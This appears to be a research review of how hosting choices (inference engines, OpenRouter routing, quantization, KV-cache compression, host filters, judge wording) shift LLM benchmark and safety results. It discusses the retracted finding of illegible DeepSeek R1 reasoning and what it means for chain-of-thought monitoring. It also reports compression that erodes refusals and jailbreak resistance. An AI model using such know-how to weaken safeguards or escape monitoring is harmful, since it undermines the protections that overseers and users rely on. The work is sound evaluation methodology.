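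| Model | Benchmark | Lowest score (%) | Highest score (%) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | Math | 61.9 | 78.5 | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Math | 74.3 | 84.5 | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | Science | 27.3 | 35.9 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | Science | 40.2 | 45.5 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3 30B | Math | 91.7 | 91.8 | 0.1 |

Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, produced the lowest score in the first three rows. Two of its defaults explain most of the shortfall in math. It added an extra start marker to the prompt, even when told to send the prompt unchanged, and it penalized tokens that had already appeared in the text. Removing the marker raised Llama's math score by 8.3 points and turning off the penalty raised it by 1.7, which together roughly equal its ten-point shortfall against the reference. For the DeepSeek model, the same changes raised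 the score by 7.4 and 11.7 points. Those gains add up to more than the shortfall, so the effects of the two defaults must partly overlap.

Researchers can correct such defaults once they know about them. The remaining differences come from the arithmetic and are harder to remove. They can change a score by a few points in either direction. For instance, many engines save time by reusing calculations for text they have already processed. Turning this feature off raised the DeepSeek model's score on 198 science questions by 3.5 points (seven more correct answers) in Ollama and lowered it by 0.5 points (one fewer) in another engine, llama.cpp.

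Repeating a test on one engine would not reveal these differences. Pape and colleagues ran every combination with twelve random seeds, and most engines produced exactly the same score each time. A group could get 61.9% in all twelve runs while another group using the same weights got a score 16.6 points away.

The ranking of models was more stable than their scores. It matched the reference in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark, mostly because the models' scores were far apart. On JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, the DeepSeek model's vulnerability varied by 8.9 points between engines.

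The 16.6-point gap is not an estimate of how much commercial hosts differ, because Pape and colleagues chose software that people run themselves, tested no model larger than 30 billion parameters, and found the largest gap in an engine with unsuitable defaults. But outsiders usually can't tell which engine a host uses. Even among 2,257 papers whose authors ran the model themselves but published no code, only 36% named the engine.

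### A million labels for the same sentences

Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, tested the common advice that an open-weight model at temperature zero gives reproducible labels. They used OpenRouter to classify sentences from British party manifestos by ideology, with eight models and 33 hosts, classifying each sentence 100 times. They also ran five model configurations on their own hardware, and collected about a million labels in all.

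On the researchers' own hardware, the labels at temperature zero were the same every time. Through OpenRouter, the share of sentences that received the same label in all 100 repetitions ranged from 26% to 92%, depending on the model.

This measure is very strict. Suppose each call has an independent 1% chance of giving a sentence a label other than its usual one. The chance that all 100 labels agree is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If every sentence behaved this way, the lowest result, 26%, would mean that only 1.3% of calls gave an unusual label, and the highest, 92%, that fewer than 0.1% did. But sentences vary, and a few ambiguous ones may change labels constantly while the rest never do, so the true rate could be much higher. Even so, 26% does not mean that a researcher who labels each sentence once gets 74% of the labels wrong.

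Differences between hosts explain only part of the variation. To see how the two parts separate, take one sentence with two possible labels, A and B, and suppose that host h gives label A with probability pₕ. If all hosts receive the same number of requests, the total variance is

average of pₕ(1 − pₕ) + variance of pₕ across hosts.

The first term measures how much answers vary within each host, and the second measures how much they vary between hosts. If one host always answers A and another always answers B, all the variance is between hosts, and pinning either host removes it. If both hosts answer A half the time at random, all the variance is within hosts, and pinning removes none of it. Higton and colleagues found that most of the variance was within hosts for five of the eight models. For those five, pinning would have removed only the smaller, between-host part, though it would also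 have shown where the remaining variance came from.

The perfect result on the team's own hardware suggests that the variation comes from the hosting rather than the weights. A commercial server handles many customers' requests at once, and the mix changes from moment to moment. Parikh cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which 1,000 identical requests to Qwen3 235B at temperature zero produced 80 different replies. Hosts may also run one model on several kinds of hardware. Higton and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the raw replies and all available metadata.

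### Tests of which model is behind an endpoint

Variable replies do not show that a host has switched models. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin treated this as a statistical question. They collected replies from an API and from a trusted copy of the weights, then tested whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. Their statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares the similarity of replies within each set with the similarity between the sets:

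MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are replies from the API, y and y′ are replies from the trusted copy, and k scores how similar two replies are. If the distributions are the same, the result is zero apart from sampling error. According to Parikh, 11 of the 31 Llama endpoints tested differed from Meta's weights.

The test in *Model Equality Testing* reacts to any difference, including an added instruction, so its result does not show that 11 hosts had substituted another model. In AgentProv's experiments, the test wrongly rejected the correct model 67% of the time when an extra instruction came before the prompt.

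Parikh asked instead which known model an endpoint resembles most. He sent 94 models 96 simple requests, such as "Name a bird", asking for one word in reply, and recorded eight answers to each. Models often agree on the obvious answer, but each also has unusual favorites that it repeats. Parikh then scored an endpoint's answers against each model m as

score(m) = Σ log [(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)],

where n is how often model m gave that answer before, N is the number of recorded answers from m to that question, and V is the number of different answers from all the models, plus one. The model with the highest score is the match. Suppose a model said "petrichor" in six of eight replies to "Name a smell", and V is 20. Another "petrichor" then gets 6.1/10, or 0.61, while a model that had never used the word gets 0.01. The added 0.1 prevents one unfamiliar answer from ruling a model out. With 40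 answers, this method picked the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of trials.

On 2 October 2026, Parikh pinned 104 OpenRouter endpoints one at a time, with fallback off, and asked each one all the questions four times. He could score 96, covering 13 open-weight models, and the audit cost $7.20. The closest match was the advertised model for 92 of the 96. He re-examined the other four over the following days.

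| Model requested | Closest match | What the follow-up found | Parikh's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | Replies that named Gemma 4, and token counts that matched Gemma's | Substituted model |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | Other K2.5 endpoints also matched K2 with reasoning off | Probably K2.5 without reasoning |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral Small 2603 | The developer's own API, with 12 extra tokens in every prompt | Unresolved |
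| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.8 27B | A different closest match in each later run, and unusually long reasoning | Unresolved |

The token counts are the best evidence that the Maverick endpoint was serving a different model. Model families split text into tokens differently, and customers pay by the token. For three test messages, the endpoint billed 20, 43 and 24 input tokens, the same counts as Gemma 4 at other hosts. Other Maverick endpoints billed 15, 40 and 21. The host told Parikh that it was running Meta's official release but did not address the counts. OpenRouter reproduced the counts, and by 20 October it no longer listed the endpoint.

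A researcher could easily have reached this endpoint by accident. On the day of the audit, four of ten calls to Maverick under default routing returned Gemma's token counts. Parikh collected his reference answers for Maverick by the same route in July and September, and he estimates that about 0.5% of those came from Gemma. A summer study would therefore have tested almost only Maverick, but rerunning the same script in early October might have tested a mixture of two developers' models.

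The 92 matching endpoints did not all behave identically. In a second test, Parikh compared each endpoint with the other hosts of the same model and flagged 22 as different, including the four mismatches. The other 18 seemed to run the right model but gave measurably different answers. Reasoning settings are one likely cause. Of 15 endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 reasoned before almost every answer, three never did, and one did so on 38% of calls. IRIS, another identification method that Parikh describes, distinguished two hosts of the same model in 14 of 15 pairs.

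Parikh's method always picks one of its 94 models, so it would assign an unfamiliar model to its closest relative among them. A host that knew the questions could also evade detection by forwarding them to the genuine model and sending everything else to a cheaper one. Dai and Fan's counting test, which exposed a reseller, similarly compares mistakes. Researchers can also fingerprint models by their replies to safety benchmarks.

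Private models can also receive hidden text along with the user's prompt. A one-line question was billed as 1,247 input tokens on Grok 4.7, compared with 12 on GPT-4o. The extra text was the same in every call, but Parikh could not see it or tell whether OpenRouter or the developer, xAI, had added it.

### Output limits, allowlists and exclusion lists

Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, found a simpler difference between hosts, in maximum reply length, while testing 38 models on graduate economics problems through OpenRouter. He wanted to allow replies of up to 32,000 tokens, but on 27 May 2026 OpenRouter listed two endpoints for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, with limits of 4,096 and about 16,000 tokens. R1's hidden reasoning counts toward the limit, so the 4,096-token endpoint could lose answers most often on the hardest problems, where R1 reasons longest.

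OpenRouter callers can avoid an unsuitable host by listing either the hosts to exclude (the `ignore` field) or the only hosts that may answer (the `only` field). Akimitsu excluded at least one host for 12 of his models. He had first tried to pin each model to a named host with fallback off, but OpenRouter could not match the names on his account, and every such call failed. He prefers exclusion because an outdated or misspelled name excludes no host, so the call still goes through.

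An exclusion list can fail without an error, which is a reason to prefer an allowlist for an evaluation. Suppose a researcher excludes R1's 4,096-token host, and the host's name on OpenRouter later changes. Requests can then reach that host again, and the researcher may not notice until the scores look odd, if at all. A host that starts offering R1 during the study also becomes eligible automatically, whatever its precision or template. An allowlist keeps the new host out, and if a listed name no longer matches, the calls stop. Fixing the name may take an afternoon, but other hosts' replies don't enter the dataset unnoticed.

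Akimitsu reduced this risk by also recording why each reply had stopped, retrying those that had hit a limit, and leaving the ones that still failed unscored. Only 133 of his 45,600 planned replies went unscored for this reason. This check works well for output limits because the problem is visible in the reply itself. It would not catch a host that uses a different template or lower precision, because that host's replies end normally.

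An allowlist also has to be narrow, ideally one endpoint given by its full name, because OpenRouter can spread the prompts among all the hosts on the list. OpenRouter's `order` field is weaker than an allowlist because it only sets a preference unless the caller also turns fallback off. Researchers who need more than one host can run the full test on each and report the results separately, since a pooled rate can hide differences between hosts. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used this design for DeepSeek and Qwen, with two pinned hosts for each model and 50 runs per host. DeepSeek's rate of missing planted information was 61% at Baidu and 42% at Novita.

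### Changes under the same name over time

Concern about models changing is older than aggregators like OpenRouter. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (2022) reported ten runs of a language test on OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and warned that nobody could reproduce the results exactly once OpenAI changed the model behind the API. The average score was 70.42% in one run and 70.53% in another, so variation between calls was not a serious problem for that study.

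The best-known early evidence of a change is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Akimitsu cites its finding that accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, about chance level. The API name was an alias that had moved from one snapshot to the next, so pinning the March snapshot would have avoided the drop.

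Pinning a snapshot protects less against faults in the service. Anthropic states in its documentation that it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID, but it also reported that infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded Claude's replies between August and early September 2025. A safety test run in those weeks might give a different result in October, even with the same snapshot, host and settings. The original researchers could not have known about the bugs at the time, but anyone who recorded the date of each call could later check whether it fell in the affected period.

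Researchers have since developed ways to monitor endpoints from outside. Leshin and colleagues' Stability Monitor, which Parikh describes, repeatedly samples replies and checks whether their distribution has shifted. It can detect changes in model version, engine and quantization, and they used it to show that some hosts of the same model were more stable than others. Parikh's one-word questions offer a rougher check, which showed no sign of drift in 14 models. The models' most common answers matched those from weeks or months earlier on 89% of questions. Two halves of a single day's answers matched on 84%, though each half contained fewer samples.

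Replies vary even when nothing has changed, so a comparison across days needs a same-day comparison as a baseline. Zhu and Zhang (2026) sent identical requests to shared endpoints on consecutive days and found an agreement of 0.78 between the results. Without a figure for two runs on the same day, a reader can't tell how much of the disagreement came from changes overnight.

### Why some differences are large and others small

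*ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, provides the strongest evidence that hosts may matter little. It found differences between endpoints of only −0.025 to +0.021, or about two points in either direction on a percentage scale. The largest differences are the 19-point gap for DeepSeek and one found in *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), which tested whether judge models report that evidence conflicts or wrongly pick a side. When gpt-oss-120b received the same cases and instructions through two routes at temperature zero, it gave different verdicts on 22% of the cases.

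| Source | What varied | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gull and colleagues | Endpoint | Difference in score, on a scale from 0 to 1 | −0.025 to +0.021 |
| Pape and colleagues | Engine | Gap between highest and lowest benchmark score | 0.1 to 16.6 points |
| *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity* | Host | Rate of missing planted information | 42% and 61% |
| *Cherry-pick Override* | Route | Verdicts that differed between routes | 62 of 279 |
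| Higton and colleagues | Repeated calls across hosts | Sentences with the same label 100 times | 26% to 92% |

Some of the contrast comes from the measures used. Suppose that, on a second host, 12 of the refusal test's 100 prompts change from refusal to compliance and ten change the other way. The outcome changes on 22% of prompts, but the refusal rate falls by only two points. An average can look stable while many individual results change. A stable average is enough for someone who only needs the overall rate, but not for someone who wants to know which prompts get past a model's safeguards.

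Changes in verdicts between routes don't always cancel out. In *Cherry-pick Override*, the judge wrongly picked a side in 48.3% of conflicting cases on the first route and 38.8% on the second. The paper does not claim that the rates differ, because the confidence intervals overlap. But both routes were tested on the same cases, so the verdicts can be compared case by case, which is more sensitive. Between the first route and the second, 28 verdicts changed from picking a side to "conflicting", and five changed the other way. If both directions were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 times. This suggests a real shift between the two runs, although one run per route cannot show whether the host or the timing caused it.

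How much results differ between hosts also depends on the task. Software can mostly check *ENGTRACE* answers against known values, and two hosts can word a solution differently and still reach the same number. The best models also score between 0.97 and 0.99, so there are few problems where a small difference between hosts could change the result. Judging ideology or conflicting evidence involves many more borderline cases. Agents that work through many steps may be especially sensitive, because one different choice early in a task can change everything they do afterward.

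Gull and colleagues also matched the models' settings closely and turned reasoning on wherever they could. GPT-5.4 mini gained 0.118 when they set its reasoning effort to medium instead of leaving it at the default, almost five times the largest difference between endpoints. Someone comparing hosts at their default settings might mistake that effect for a difference between hosts, which could easily happen with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

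The largest published gaps are also partly due to selection. Pape and colleagues' 16.6-point gap is the widest of 20, and many of the others are under four points. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity* gives DeepSeek as an example of how much hosts can differ, not as a typical case. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, compared hosts of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In writing about that comparison, *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) likewise picked out the test with the greatest variance, although each host's score on it was averaged over 32 runs, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

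Refusal tests are probably among the more sensitive to hosting differences, because a model's first few words can decide the outcome. One published finding, about illegible reasoning, is already in doubt because of how the model was hosted. A researcher can check a particular test by running it twice on one host and once on another, close together in time. If results differ on 20 of 100 prompts between the two runs on the first host, and on 22 between hosts, changing hosts has added little variation. If the two runs on the first host differ on only three prompts, but results still differ on 22 between hosts, the second host is probably serving the model differently.

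## Safety findings that depended on how the model was served

Arun Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (NeurIPS 2025) reported that DeepSeek R1 often reasoned in text that people could not follow. In April 2026, another researcher reran Jose's code through a different host, and the gibberish disappeared. Jose accepted that a bad setup at the original host had contaminated his results.

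### Illegible reasoning in DeepSeek R1

Reasoning models such as R1 write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Some safety researchers want to catch harmful plans by reading those steps, which works only if the steps are readable. Jose's result suggested a serious limit on this kind of monitoring and came up repeatedly in later debates.

Jose gave R1 the first 100 questions of GPQA Diamond, the science benchmark, without the multiple-choice options, and collected three replies to each. GPT-4o then scored each chain of thought, giving higher scores to text that was harder to read. The average was 4.30, and Jose reported that 29.4% of the replies scored above 7. The worst passages were strings of unrelated words and fragments.

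Jose's OpenRouter settings allowed two hosts, Targon and Nebius, but the saved records show that every request went to Targon. A researcher who writes as nostalgebraist had often used R1 through OpenRouter and usually found its reasoning readable, so he suspected that a badly configured server had caused the gibberish. Jose replied that, as he remembered it, the hosts with legible reasoning were the ones serving a quantized R1. That would mean the unquantized model itself produced the gibberish.

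In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), nostalgebraist points out that Jose had requested Targon's 8-bit endpoint. Novita, the host in the new test, also seemed to serve R1 at 8 bits, so the advertised precision could not explain the difference.

An exact re-run was no longer possible because Targon and Nebius had stopped offering R1 on OpenRouter, leaving only Novita and Azure. In a first attempt, nostalgebraist let OpenRouter choose between them, but many of Azure's replies had no final answer, apparently because R1 had reached a length limit while still reasoning. He then repeated the test on Novita alone.

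| Measure | Targon (Jose's replies) | Novita (new replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Replies scoring 7 or more | About 20% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The 20% is nostalgebraist's own count. He could not reproduce Jose's 29.4% from any of the saved runs. It hardly matters which figure is used, because no Novita reply scored above 5.

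The legibility scores alone cannot show which host was at fault. Accuracy is better evidence, because a faulty setup is more likely to make a model worse at science than better. R1's share of wrong answers was 11.5 points lower on Novita than on Targon. The gap was widest on the questions where Targon's reasoning had been least legible, with 78% of answers wrong on Targon and 48% on Novita. That wider gap is probably exaggerated, because these questions were selected for Targon's poor performance, and a second run on Targon might also have done better on them. The overall gap does not have this problem.

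DeepSeek's own API would have been the natural reference, but it no longer offered R1. R1's weights are public, so a group with enough hardware could still run the model and see how legible its reasoning is. Nobody has identified the fault at Targon, and it may be impossible to find without access to that endpoint.

### What Jose conceded and what survives

Jose wrote that his paper "doesn't substantiate some of its claims and conclusions with good evidence". He said he should have tested different hosts on capability benchmarks to find out which served R1 properly, instead of relying on OpenRouter's labels. He had also heard that GPT-4o gave poor scores to some reasoning that was readable but hard to follow, though he considered this a smaller problem.

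The claim that R1 itself often reasons illegibly has therefore lost its main support. The new test did not cover the paper's other models. Jose thinks his results for Qwen models may depend less on the host, but he is not confident.

He also still defends his evidence that illegible reasoning is of some use to models. In one experiment, he collected 100 replies to each of 100 questions and found very little overall correlation between legibility and correctness. On many individual questions, however, the more legible replies were correct either more often or less often than the others. If a misconfigured host produced those replies, they may show only how a damaged model behaves.

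The accuracy figures do not settle this question. The comparison between Targon and Novita is evidence only about whether garbled reasoning helps a model less than readable reasoning does. Garbled reasoning could still help more than no reasoning at all. To test that, someone would have to stop the model when its reasoning becomes garbled and make it answer at once. nostalgebraist suspects that the gibberish was useless but did not run that test.

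The case also doesn't show that reasoning models always stay legible. In his experience, OpenAI's o3 typically begins a GPQA question in odd but readable language and soon becomes unintelligible. This is an informal observation about a different model, but it means the paper's general worry could be right even though its R1 evidence was not.

### Compression can change refusals

Precision did not explain the R1 case, but it can change the results of safety tests. Researchers isolate its effect by running open-weight models themselves and comparing the original weights with compressed copies.

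Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability of Large Language Models*, wrote 1,067 difficult safety questions and had people label the replies. They first tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and later extended the study to 66 compressed variants of four models. No compression method was consistently the safest. In the first version, safety changed little on average when models were compressed to 4 bits and fell more at 2 bits, especially for Llama.

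The compression method could matter as much as the number of bits. On a separate test of factual accuracy, Mistral-7B scored 71.8% with its original weights, 70.8% after 4-bit compression with AWQ, and 51.9% after 4-bit compression with QUIK. The choice of test mattered too. A test made up of multiple-choice safety questions could not distinguish the original Llama from a copy whose safety training someone had deliberately disabled, so it could easily miss a smaller loss. The 4-bit models scored slightly higher than the originals on this test on average, but that is weak evidence that compression left their safety intact.

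Ordinary quality checks can also miss the problem. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, examined 51 combinations of model and precision, using six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine of them, text quality stayed within two points of the baseline or improved, while the refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The 68-point drop was for Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest Llama in the study, after 4-bit compression with the GPTQ method. When a judge model labeled the replies, the largest drop for any GPTQ model was 51 points. At 8 bits, no model's refusal rate changed by more than 2.6 points on the judge's labels.

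Other studies disagree about the direction of the effect. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that every compression technique it tested weakened safety. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto) also found a consistent decline, in tests covering English, Korean and Arabic. But *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) found that 4-bit compression made one small model more compliant and another less compliant.

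| Source | Model | What the researchers compressed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadadekar | Llama 3.2 1B | Weights, to 4 bits (GPTQ) | Refusal rate fell by 68 points |
| Kadadekar | Llama 3.2 3B | Weights, to 4 bits (GPTQ) | Refusal rate fell by 21 points |
| Kaya | Llama 3.2 3B | Weights, to 4 bits (default method) | Compliance with jailbreaks fell by 10.3 points |
| Kaya | Qwen2.5 3B | Weights, to 4 bits (default method) | Harmful continuations rose by 6.2 points |
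| Kaya | Qwen3 4B | Weights, to 4 bits (default method) | No significant change |

The two studies found opposite effects for Llama 3.2 3B, perhaps partly because Kadadekar used plain harmful requests, while Kaya used 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise the request. A GPTQ version of the model that Kaya built also complied with fewer jailbreaks than the original, by 5.2 points.

Kaya started Qwen2.5 3B's replies with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply from a copy of the model altered not to refuse, then let the model continue. The judge model rated 24.2% of the compressed model's replies harmful, compared with 18.0% of the original's. In a sample that Kaya labeled, the increase was 19.4 points, but the confidence interval ran from 6 to 33. The judge model missed many replies that Kaya counted as harmful, often because the length limit had cut them off just as they began to comply.

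### Why two 4-bit copies can behave differently

Kaya also tested whether these changes came from the size of the rounding errors or from their exact pattern. If W stands for the original weights and E for the errors that compression adds, the compressed model has weights W + E. Kaya built models with weights

W + aE,

where a = 1 gives the compressed model, a = ½ halves every error and a = −1 reverses them all. If only the size mattered, reversing the errors would make no difference. Instead, the estimated effect changed sign in both models, although neither reversed model differed significantly from its original. Across the whole range, from −1 to 2, compliance rose by about 4.6 points per unit of a for Qwen2.5 3B and fell by about 7.2 points for Llama 3.2 3B.

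Kaya then made six more versions of each model with random errors of the same size. Individual versions shifted by up to several points, but the average shifts were close to zero. The direction of each change therefore depended on the particular errors the compression software made. This could help explain why the published studies disagree, since they used different software as well as different models.

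A label such as "4-bit" gives too little information to choose a host. Two compressed copies of Qwen2.5 3B both used an average of five bits per weight, but only one showed a significant shift from the original. Researchers who used one host's 4-bit endpoint can't assume that another host's will refuse the same prompts.

Eight-bit weights seem much more reliable for estimating an overall rate. In Kaya's tests, none of the 8-bit copies' rates differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Results on individual prompts were less stable. When the first tokens of the reply were supplied, the judge's label changed on 3% to 10% of prompts, depending on the model.

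### Compression that leaves the weights alone

A host can also save memory by compressing the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for the text the model has already processed. This leaves the weights unchanged, so a host could truthfully advertise full-precision weights and still change the model's behavior.

In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) tested KV cache quantization on eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters and measured the share of the original model's refusals that turned into compliance. In vLLM, a widely used inference engine, one 8-bit cache format reversed 30.3% of Qwen2.5 7B's refusals, while a more precise 8-bit format reversed 7.1%. A commercial host could use either format.

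This measure counts only changes from refusal to compliance, so random variation alone would make it positive. It can't be compared directly with Kaya's figures, in which changes in opposite directions cancel out. But random variation probably contributed little to the result, because a simulated 8-bit cache with evenly spaced values reversed only 0.2% of the same model's refusals.

Other models were more robust. Gemma 2 9B kept almost all its refusals with a 3-bit cache but lost 91.8% of them at 2 bits. Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals at 4 bits, although its perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, had risen by only 3%. A host that monitored only perplexity would have seen little sign of the lost refusals. The larger Mistral Small 24B showed no such collapse at 4 bits.

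Most of the evidence on compressed weights comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so it may not apply to R1, which is far larger. Even among small models, the choice of model often matters more than how much its weights are compressed. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) found that 4-bit compression lowered the rate at which Qwen2.5 7B refused unethical medical requests from 37.3% to 30.7%, but the rate ranged from 10.2% to 74.9% across the five uncompressed models. Compression could easily reorder models with similar scores but would be unlikely to reverse a gap that large.

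### When a host's filter looks like a refusal

A host can also change a refusal rate without changing the model. Some hosts run a separate content filter, which blocks certain prompts before they reach the model or removes replies afterward. Software that checks for an error code can recognize the filter if it returns one, but if the filter returns a sentence such as "I can't help with that", a judge will almost certainly label it a refusal.

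Suppose a model on its own would refuse 60 of the refusal test's 100 prompts. A host's filter blocks 25 prompts, including 20 that the model would have refused anyway. The model sees the other 75 and refuses 40 of them. If the judge counts the blocked prompts as refusals, the measured rate is 65%, which is higher than the model's own 60%. If the researcher leaves them out, the rate is 40 out of 75, or 53%, which is too low because the filter tends to catch the same obvious requests that the model would refuse.

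The right figure depends on the question. A company deciding whether to offer a chatbot may want to know what users can get from the whole service, including the filter. A study comparing two models' safety training needs the models' own replies, so Azure's default filter could distort its results.

A filter can also hide a real change. If a host compresses a model and the model then complies with ten more harmful requests, a filter that blocks those ten replies would leave the measured refusal rate the same. Another group that ran the same compressed model without the filter would find a lower rate and might conclude that the first study was wrong.

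There seems to be no published experiment that measures how much a commercial host's filter changes a model's refusal rate. For an open-weight model, researchers could do this fairly simply by running the weights on their own hardware with and without the filter, if they can get a copy of it, or by comparing their local results with the host's. Comparing with the host would also pick up differences in precision and templates, so they would need to look for signs of the filter, such as identical wording in reply to unrelated prompts.

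### A disputed review of research code

In July 2026, a research fellow in AI control, the study of how to use AI models safely even if they might be untrustworthy, published a review of research code that calls OpenRouter. The first version said that 31 of 32 influential AI safety codebases used the service unsafely. Claude, which had done most of the work, found 35 codebases that mentioned OpenRouter, identified 32 that used it for reported results, and judged that all of those except nostalgebraist's left their data open to some kind of corruption.

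One critic agreed with the general warning but objected to presenting Claude's classification as a finding, because Claude had counted MathArena, which tests mathematical ability, as AI safety research. The critic also disputed a related audit of hosts, in which Claude had marked Anthropic down for giving no written guarantee that a model stays fixed under its dated name, although Anthropic's documentation contains such a statement.

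In response, the author moved the figure to a footnote, changed the description to "AI and AI Safety" codebases, said that he had only spot-checked the numbers, and acknowledged the mistake about Anthropic. The critic thought the revised post was much better and withdrew his vote against it.

The figure of 31 out of 32 is not an estimate of how many safety studies have wrong results or are at risk of them, because Claude chose the codebases, nobody has checked all its classifications, and the sample includes work outside AI safety. The author wrote that determining whether a study's findings had changed would take detailed knowledge of that study. The review is more useful for its specific cases. For example, logs for QwQ-32B, one of the Qwen models, show that with the same settings, most requests went to Nebius in one run and to DeepInfra in another.

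### Findings that changed and findings that might have

Only the R1 result has clearly changed after publication because someone used a different host. Even for R1, the evidence is a comparison between two hosts at different times, without a trusted copy of the model as a reference, but the size of the difference and Jose's own response make it convincing.

The gap in DeepSeek's overclaiming rate between Baidu and Novita is a different kind of case because the researchers tested both hosts and published both rates, so readers knew from the start that the rate depended on the host. The compression experiments show that a host could change a safety score by compressing the model, but none of them links a wrong score in a published study to a compressed endpoint.

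Studies that let OpenRouter choose the host risk getting results that depend on the host, but many of their conclusions may be correct. SpeechMap, a project that tests how models respond to requests about controversial topics, collects replies from several hosts, so its results combine differences between models with differences between hosts. That may be reasonable if the aim is to describe what OpenRouter's users receive. Because SpeechMap records the host for each reply, other researchers can compare the results by host. If a study did not record the host, they would have to repeat the test to find out whether it mattered.

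## Comparing safety scores when studies test different models

The average safety score of AI models can improve from one study to the next even if no model has changed. Suppose study A sends the same prompts to four models and records how often each gives an unsafe reply. Two of the models are then withdrawn, and a year later study B tests the remaining two along with two new models.

| Model | Study A | Study B | Study B with a stricter judge |
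|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4% | 4% | 7% |
| Q | 8% | 8% | 11% |
| R (retired) | 20% | – | – |
| S (retired) | 40% | – | – |
| T (new) | – | 6% | 9% |
| U (new) | – | 10% | 13% |
| Average | 18% | 7% | 10% |

The average falls by 11 points between the first two columns entirely because T and U replace R and S. P and Q score the same in both. Customers have a safer set of models to choose from in the second year, but the fall is not evidence that P and Q became safer.

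The last column shows what happens if study B also uses a stricter judge, which adds three points to every model's rate. The average is now 10%, so the apparent fall is eight points. The judge's effect is visible in P and Q, whose rates are each three points higher than before. If study B had tested only T and U and found 9% and 13%, nobody could tell how much of those rates came from the judge and how much from the models.

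### What anchor models can separate

P and Q are anchor models, meaning that both studies test them. The reasoning behind their use is a simple additive model:

score = model effect + study effect + error.

The model effect is how unsafe a model is. The study effect is what a study's prompts, judge, settings and hosts add to every model's score, and the error is chance variation. Subtracting an anchor's score in study A from its score in study B cancels the model effect and leaves the difference between the study effects, plus some error. Averaging this difference over several anchors reduces the error.

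Without an anchor, the equation has many solutions. If study A's effect is set at zero, a study effect of 3 with model effects of 6 and 10 exactly fits the rates of 9% and 13% for T and U, but so does a study effect of 0 with model effects of 9 and 13. More prompts would measure the two rates more precisely but wouldn't help choose between these solutions.

Two studies that share no model can still be compared through a third study that shares a model with each, but every extra link adds error. The error can be large even when two studies share models. If each study sends 100 prompts to each model, the shift estimated from P and Q has a standard error of up to about 2.6 points, almost as much as the three-point shift. With 1,000 prompts, it falls to about 0.8 points.

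Leaderboards that rely on head-to-head votes need such links too. On Chatbot Arena, users see replies from two unnamed models and pick the better one. The site then fits the Bradley-Terry model, in which model i beats model j with probability

πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ),

where π is a model's strength. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out that this model gives no reliable overall ranking if the models fall into two groups that never met, or if one group won every contest between them. The Arena listed 47 models as deprecated, and the paper found another 205 that it had silently retired by showing them to almost nobody. The Arena measures what users prefer rather than safety, but removing models could break up a safety leaderboard of this kind in the same way.

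### When a study shifts some models more than others

The additive model fails if a new judge adds one point to one model's score and 18 to another's. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment in which this happened. Zhang collected one reply from each of six models to each of 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the same replies under 12 differently worded sets of instructions.

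The table compares two of the 12 wordings. Both give the judge the same procedure and definition of harm, but one calls the judge a "senior AI safety evaluator" and the other a "seasoned content safety specialist". The last column, calculated from Zhang's rates, shows the change in odds (the number of harmful replies divided by the number of harmless ones).

| Model | Harmful replies, "evaluator" wording | Harmful replies, "specialist" wording | Shift in points | Odds multiplied by |
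|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 15.3% | 33.3% | +18.0 | 2.8 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 21.1% | +13.2 | 3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.8% | 18.7% | +12.9 | 3.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 12.1% | +8.2 | 3.4 |
| MiniMax M2 | 2.6% | 4.2% | +1.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 5.2% | +1.3 | 1.4 |

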